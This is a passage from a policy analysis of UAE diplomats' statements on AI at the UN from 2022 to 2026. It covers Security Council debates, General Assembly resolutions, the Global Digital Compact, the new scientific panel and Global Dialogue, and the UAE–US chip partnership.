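Sharaf's omission of autonomous weapons was more unusual. Ten of the other 14 Council members mentioned them or warned of autonomous killing, and the United States spoke of "autonomy" in military AI. Only Gabon, Mozambique and the UK also left the subject out, though the UK asked who would be accountable for lethal decisions on the battlefield. Sharaf also said nothing about humans losing control of AI, although Yi Zeng had just warned of human extinction and Gonçalves of systems that might no longer be "safely controllable".

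These omissions do not show that the UAE opposed limits on autonomous weapons, because a short speech has to leave things out. But Nusseibeh did not mention armies' weapons in her May 2022 speech either, and neither speech indicates what limits the UAE would accept on its own forces.

### AI, hate speech and disinformation, December 2023

On 19 December 2023, in the last weeks of its Council term, the UAE convened an Arria-formula meeting with Albania on AI, hate speech and disinformation. Sharaf and Albania's ambassador, Ferit Hoxha, chaired it. Neither the concept note by the UAE and Albanian missions to the UN, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), nor the foreign ministry's report of the meeting mentions Nusseibeh.

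The organisers wanted to build on the July debate and Resolution 2686. They asked how AI might spread hatred and false information, and how peacekeepers and others could use it to counter them. One of their questions was how to combat the AI-enabled spread of "intolerant ideology", incitement and disinformation while complying with international law. The word "ideology" reopened a disagreement over Resolution 2686, which Switzerland had wanted to deal with actions rather than ideas.

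Security Council Report's preview of the event, *Arria-formula Meeting on “Artificial Intelligence”*, identified protecting free expression as a key issue for some Council members. In the text published by the Albanian Mission to the UN (2023), Hoxha said AI could flag hate speech in real time but might also suppress legitimate speech or invade people's privacy. He wanted humans to remain part of the process. Sharaf's opening speech did not mention free expression.

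Melissa Fleming, the UN's head of communications and its main briefer, said generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video, made convincing disinformation cheap to mass-produce and hard to detect. According to the United Nations, she cited a report that the number of AI-generated news sites operating with little or no human oversight had risen from 49 to nearly 600 since May. The increase shows how easily people could set up such sites, but it doesn't measure how many readers believed them. Fleming also warned about manipulated elections, sexual images made without consent, and campaigns against climate action.

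The other briefers were Rahaf Harfoush, a digital anthropologist on Guterres's new advisory body on AI, and Jennifer Woodard, whose company, Insikt Intelligence, was researching how to use AI against online harms. The British delegate, Mungo Woodifield, added in *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI* that AI let people spread falsehoods in hundreds of languages, just before a year in which billions were expected to vote.

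Sharaf focused more on what an international framework for AI should look like than on disinformation, the subject suggested by the meeting's title. His first priority was respect for "certain differences" between countries, so that AI could develop to suit each nation or region. He also wanted to keep these differences from widening the gap between rich and poor countries, and to prevent the first countries to develop AI from gaining a lasting advantage.

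Later in the same speech, he worried that different codes of AI ethics could make international agreement difficult. The same tension between common rules and national flexibility had come up in July. The word "certain" implies that some differences would be unacceptable, but he did not say which. A country might want to adapt AI to its language, or to have AI tools avoid criticism of its government. Whoever drafts a framework would have to treat those two requests differently or say openly that they would not.

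Sharaf was a little more concrete about inequality than he had been in July. He called for strong arrangements to transfer knowledge to emerging and developing countries, "especially in this competitive geopolitical climate". Two months earlier, the United States had extended its licensing rules for exports of advanced AI chips to many more countries, including the UAE. Sharaf did not mention these controls, but his government had a direct interest in access to foreign technology.

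His other priority was AI literacy. He said people needed not only to spot fakes but also to understand how to work with AI, so that they could guide it towards ethical decisions. They should manage "how and what AI learns", not just deal with the consequences.

Developers have a good deal of influence here, because they choose the training data and correct a model's answers. But much of what Fleming described was deliberate misuse. A propagandist can ask a well-trained model for a hundred harmless-looking news stories, or download one and retrain it. Better training makes some abuses harder, but governments and platforms still have to deal with the rest.

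The media literacy campaigns that Nusseibeh had recommended in May 2022 had the narrower purpose of countering false stories. She and Sharaf were both concerned about unequal access to technology, but she focused on who could get online, while he focused on which economies would profit from AI. He did not discuss drones or the protection of hospitals' networks, two of her main subjects.

Nusseibeh's and Sharaf's statements were most alike on international law and bias, sometimes almost word for word. In May 2023, Nusseibeh said that international law should "firmly" guide the use of cyber technologies because it "continues to apply in cyberspace". Sharaf used the same phrases about AI in July. Most likely, the same officials worked on both texts, or one drafter copied from the other.

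In June 2025 Abushahab (2025), by then the UAE's ambassador, said the December meeting had highlighted the need for inclusive AI governance, strong safeguards and protection of information integrity. This was the UAE's interpretation of a meeting it had organised, and other participants had not formally agreed to that interpretation.

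## The General Assembly, the Global Digital Compact and the new UN bodies on AI

The UAE left the Security Council at the end of 2023. In 2024, states negotiated about AI mostly in the General Assembly, which adopted two resolutions on its civilian uses, one led by the United States in March and one led by China in July. The UAE co-sponsored both. Neither binds governments, but they show what wording all 193 members could accept. In December the Assembly adopted a third resolution, on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea had drafted, according to *The artificial intelligence we want*, a page from the UN's information centre in Brussels (UNRIC).

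### The two resolutions on civilian AI

The Assembly adopted the American text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, without a vote on 21 March 2024. Members resolved to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. The resolution defines these as non-military systems only, so it does not apply to autonomous weapons.

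In the resolution's strongest paragraph, the Assembly called on all states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. It did not name any such systems, so each government must decide whether its own qualify. The Assembly also encouraged testing before release, channels for reporting misuse, and labels or watermarks on AI-generated material. It encouraged states to develop the testing standards that Jack Clark had found missing in 2023, without assigning that work to anyone.

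The resolution recommends that developing countries receive funding, better internet connections and transfers of technology "on mutually agreed terms". The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that her government took these words to mean voluntary transfer. A poor country therefore cannot use the resolution to demand a company's software or chips.

The UAE was among the first 55 co-sponsors of the draft resolution on AI of 11 March 2024, according to the UN General Assembly record. China joined later. On 14 March, the United States made a statement to the press on behalf of the UAE and other co-sponsors. Representatives of 40 of them attended, according to the EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). The text lists countries but not diplomats, so it does not show whether Nusseibeh was there.

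Nusseibeh was still the UAE's ambassador on 21 March, but neither she nor any of her colleagues spoke about the draft in the Assembly. The verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), contains only one speech on it, by Thomas-Greenfield. Mexico's delegate tried to explain her country's position a few minutes later, but the Assembly's president ruled that she was too late. The UAE's silence means very little, because almost every other country was silent too.

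The Assembly adopted China's resolution on 1 July, also without a vote. It noted with concern that the AI gap between countries was widening and called for more investment and cooperation to help developing countries catch up, according to the United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American resolution "more general" and said that China's focused on capacity-building.

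This time the UAE joined the sponsors late. It is not among the 28 countries on the draft of 25 June, but the library record of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) lists it as an additional sponsor. Fu presented the draft on 1 July on behalf of 18 countries including the UAE, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024). Nusseibeh had left New York in April, so she had no part in the meeting, and no statement by her on either resolution has been found.

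The UAE could support both texts without choosing between the United States and China, because each had co-sponsored the other's resolution. Their main dispute was over investment and hardware. On the day the Assembly adopted China's resolution, Fu criticised an American proposal to restrict investment in Chinese AI. Co-sponsoring both resolutions does not keep a country that wants to buy advanced chips out of that dispute.

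### The Global Digital Compact

Nusseibeh supported the Global Digital Compact more than two years before it was adopted. On 23 May 2022, she told the Security Council that the UAE was "encouraged" by Guterres's proposal, "though we all need to champion that multilateral work further". She presented the proposal as a continuation of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which the UAE had backed.

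Guterres had proposed the compact in his September 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, where he suggested that it might promote the regulation of AI, among many other things. No draft existed when Nusseibeh spoke, so she was endorsing a negotiation, and her remark doesn't show what she or her government wanted the compact to include about AI.

Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations and circulated a first draft at the start of April 2024, the month Nusseibeh left. States adopted the compact on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, a two-day meeting at the UN in New York, as an annex to the longer Pact for the Future. Ohood Al Roumi, Minister of State for Government Development and Future, delivered the UAE's statement the next day, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Her Excellency Ohood Al Roumi leads the UAE delegation* (2024). The National (2024), an Abu Dhabi newspaper,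 reported that she stressed the importance of embracing modern technology, particularly AI.

The compact has five objectives, and AI governance is the last. Governments promise to promote scientific understanding of AI, make their national rules more compatible, help developing countries build capacity, and promote transparency and human oversight. These promises are not legally binding, and the compact does not create a regulator. Compatible rules can still differ, so the compact leaves room for the national flexibility that Sharaf asked for in 2023.

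The Global Digital Compact's most practical result was an agreement to set up two new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

States took another 11 months to agree how these bodies would work. The General Assembly adopted the terms on 26 August 2025, according to UNRIC.

The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and summarise the evidence without telling governments what to do. Of the three models Guterres offered the Security Council in 2023, the panel most resembles the one for climate science. The panel cannot inspect laboratories or make companies hand over data. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace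 Prize.

The Global Dialogue is a recurring meeting at which governments discuss AI with companies, scientists and campaigners. It covers only civilian AI. The first session was in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two co-chairs, told the Geneva meeting that its objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

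The panel published its first findings days before the Geneva session. It warned that AI was advancing faster than science and regulation (Massoud, 2026, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*). Guterres told delegates in Geneva that the experts were also worried about the concentration of computing power, data and talent in a few companies and countries, and about AI-generated lies that are as persuasive as the truth.

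He then asked for much more than either body can deliver. He wanted common minimum standards for the most advanced systems, shared methods for testing them, and a rule that people must make and answer for high-stakes decisions in justice, health care and policing. He also called for a child safety pledge by AI companies, disclosure of the carbon, water and land that AI uses, and a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in poorer countries. Governments and companies would have to agree to each of these separately.

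### Nusseibeh's speech of September 2025

Nusseibeh spoke in the General Assembly's annual debate on 27 September 2025, two days after the UN formally launched the Global Dialogue. Most of her speech was about Gaza, Sudan and other conflicts. She discussed AI in two sentences, between passages on foreign investment and climate change.

In the first, she said the UAE had tried to use science, technology and AI to advance sustainable development around the world. In the second, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Statement at the 80th Session of the United Nations General Assembly* (2025), she said the UAE helped other countries develop their own technology "while respecting their national values and priorities" and ensured that they used it responsibly and ethically, in accordance with international law.

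The offer of help is the easiest part to assess because there are examples. In September 2024 the UAE and the UN Development Programme launched a website for the Arab region with open-source AI models, datasets and training materials (UNDP, 2024). The UAE also has an AI project with Bhutan. Free models and training are less useful to a government that lacks computers and reliable electricity, and Nusseibeh did not say how much of the UAE's help consists of equipment.

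Respect for national values is uncontroversial to some extent. In the American-led resolution, too, the Assembly accepted that states would regulate AI according to their own priorities. A country may reasonably want a system that works in its own language or gives its farmers advice suited to local conditions. But governments also use national values to justify censorship, and a supplier that promises to respect those values has a reason not to ask what a ministry will do with its software.

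Nusseibeh's reference to international law could set a limit here. If the law takes priority, the UAE should refuse to support any use that violates it, whatever the recipient's values. However, there is no worldwide treaty on AI, and the UAE is not a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. She also did not mention human rights in this passage, although the resolution her government had co-sponsored devoted a paragraph to them.

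She also did not explain how the UAE ensures responsible use in another country. It could write conditions into contracts, or run the systems in its own data centres and cut off customers who abuse them. She may not have meant "ensuring" so strictly. The UN's copy of the speech (United Arab Emirates, 2025) is labelled "unofficial translation", which suggests that she spoke in Arabic, so the English verb is weak evidence of exactly what she meant.

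In the UAE's speech the previous year, Sheikh Shakhboot bin Nahyan Al Nahyan, another minister of state, had called for more investment in AI and similar technologies to speed up development and close gaps between countries, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Statement at The General Debate of the 79th Session* (2024). He attached no ethical or legal conditions to AI. Nusseibeh kept the emphasis on development but added conditions about ethics, law and national values.

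The change is larger when compared with her own speech of May 2022, which warned about terrorists' drones. In 2025 she still spoke about extremism and hate speech, but she did not connect them with AI. This is partly because a minister has to cover all of foreign policy in the annual debate. She also did not mention the new panel or the Dialogue, even though she called for stronger multilateral institutions and one of her cabinet colleagues had just helped to launch the Dialogue.

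### Other Emirati speakers, 2025 and 2026

That colleague, Minister of Foreign Trade Thani Al Zeyoudi, presented the project with Bhutan alongside its prime minister, Tshering Tobgay, at the launch on 25 September 2025. Al Zeyoudi said the two countries had already found uses for AI in public services, farming, health care, finance and education, and that the views of poorer countries were essential to governing AI.

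According to *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance*, a report in the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi, Al Zeyoudi wanted conditions that speed up innovation, "alongside guardrails to mitigate the risks". He didn't specify the guardrails or the risks. He was a little more specific about infrastructure, which he wanted to place in "trusted ecosystems" so that access to AI would be safe and reliable. The UAE is building data centres to serve foreign customers, so its trade minister was also promoting the country's commercial interests, though his proposal may be sound.

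In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed Tuka Alhanai, a computer engineer at New York University Abu Dhabi, to the scientific panel. Sharaf said the UAE was ready to support the panel's first report and to help shape AI governance "in ways that mitigate risks while maximizing opportunities". Abushahab expressed "tremendous pride" and said Alhanai's research reflected the UAE's investment in AI.

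UAE officials' pride in Tuka Alhanai's appointment is understandable, but the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs went too far when it described her as "one of two representatives from the Arab region" in *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). Panel members don't represent a region or a government. The panel is useful only if readers believe its experts would report an inconvenient finding about their own country, and officials don't help Alhanai when they present her seat as a national achievement. Her comment in the same notice was mostly about working with fellow experts, though she too hoped to highlight the contributions of the UAE and its region.

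Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, represented the UAE's president at the Geneva session in July. The two main accounts of what he said differ in emphasis. The National reported that he wanted to keep AI from becoming tyrannical by making it available to "the many ... not just the few" and by spreading its infrastructure around the world. He also called for an independent judiciary so that "institutions like the UN can shape the future of AI".

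If he meant an international court or tribunal, this is the boldest institutional idea in any of the UAE's statements on AI, but he may have meant something looser. The state news agency's account, Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026), omits it, and no other Emirati speaker has taken it up.

The state agency focused on a different proposal, in which Al Olama asked governments to shift their attention from regulation to "governance of impact and outcomes", and from individual AI models to the wider system of institutions that use them. This has some merit, because a regulator who looks only at a language model will not see whether it is helping a doctor or a swindler write letters.

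A regulator who waits for outcomes acts only after someone has been harmed, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. This is why Guterres, at the same meeting, asked for common tests of the most advanced systems, and why the American-led resolution encourages testing before release. Al Olama did not reject such tests, and he told Guterres that the UAE supported the UN's work on a global framework. But he preferred lighter rules, much as Sharaf had in 2023.

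He also announced that the UAE would use agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its government operations within two years. Guterres warned the same audience that public institutions were "not ready for machines that decide". The state agency's account gives no details of which decisions officials would keep for themselves, so it is unclear how well the UAE's plan fits his advice.

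Nusseibeh appeared at UN headquarters on 26 October 2026 as a candidate for Secretary-General. She argued that the UN could not go on as before while development funds shrank and governments grew further apart (Massoud, 2026, *UAE's Lana Nusseibeh says she would take political risks to secure peace*). No statement by her on AI at the UN in 2026 has been found, but she may well have discussed it, since candidates answer many questions.

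Her views on AI would matter if she became Secretary-General, partly because the Secretary-General recommends the members of the scientific panel, and the current members' terms end in early 2029. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) described the choice of Guterres's successor as critical.

### Between the UN and Washington

The United States, which had led the resolution of March 2024, changed course under President Donald Trump. On 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch, its representative told the Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he argued that overregulation concentrates power, stifles innovation and makes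 it more likely that somebody will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an obstacle to progress.

The UAE had good reason not to quarrel with him. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced an AI partnership and a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States and to keep American technology from reaching unauthorised users. That November, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to the Emirati company G42.

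So far the UAE has supported the UN's work without contradicting its partner, the United States, largely because the new bodies are weak. One is a panel that summarises research and the other is a meeting that ends in a summary, and neither amounts to centralised control. Al Olama and the American representative both feared tyranny and wanted AI to spread widely. They differed over the UN, because Al Olama wanted it to be able to shape the technology. If he meant his independent judiciary to have power over states or companies, it is the sort of institution that the United States had rejected ten months earlier.

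The partnership probably constrains the UAE's AI policy more than anything it has signed in New York. Washington could stop the supply of American chips if the UAE broke its promises about them, whereas ignoring the Global Digital Compact could bring complaints from other governments. Where the help that Nusseibeh said the UAE was giving other countries runs on American hardware, its terms may depend on US export rules as well as on the recipients' "national values and priorities".
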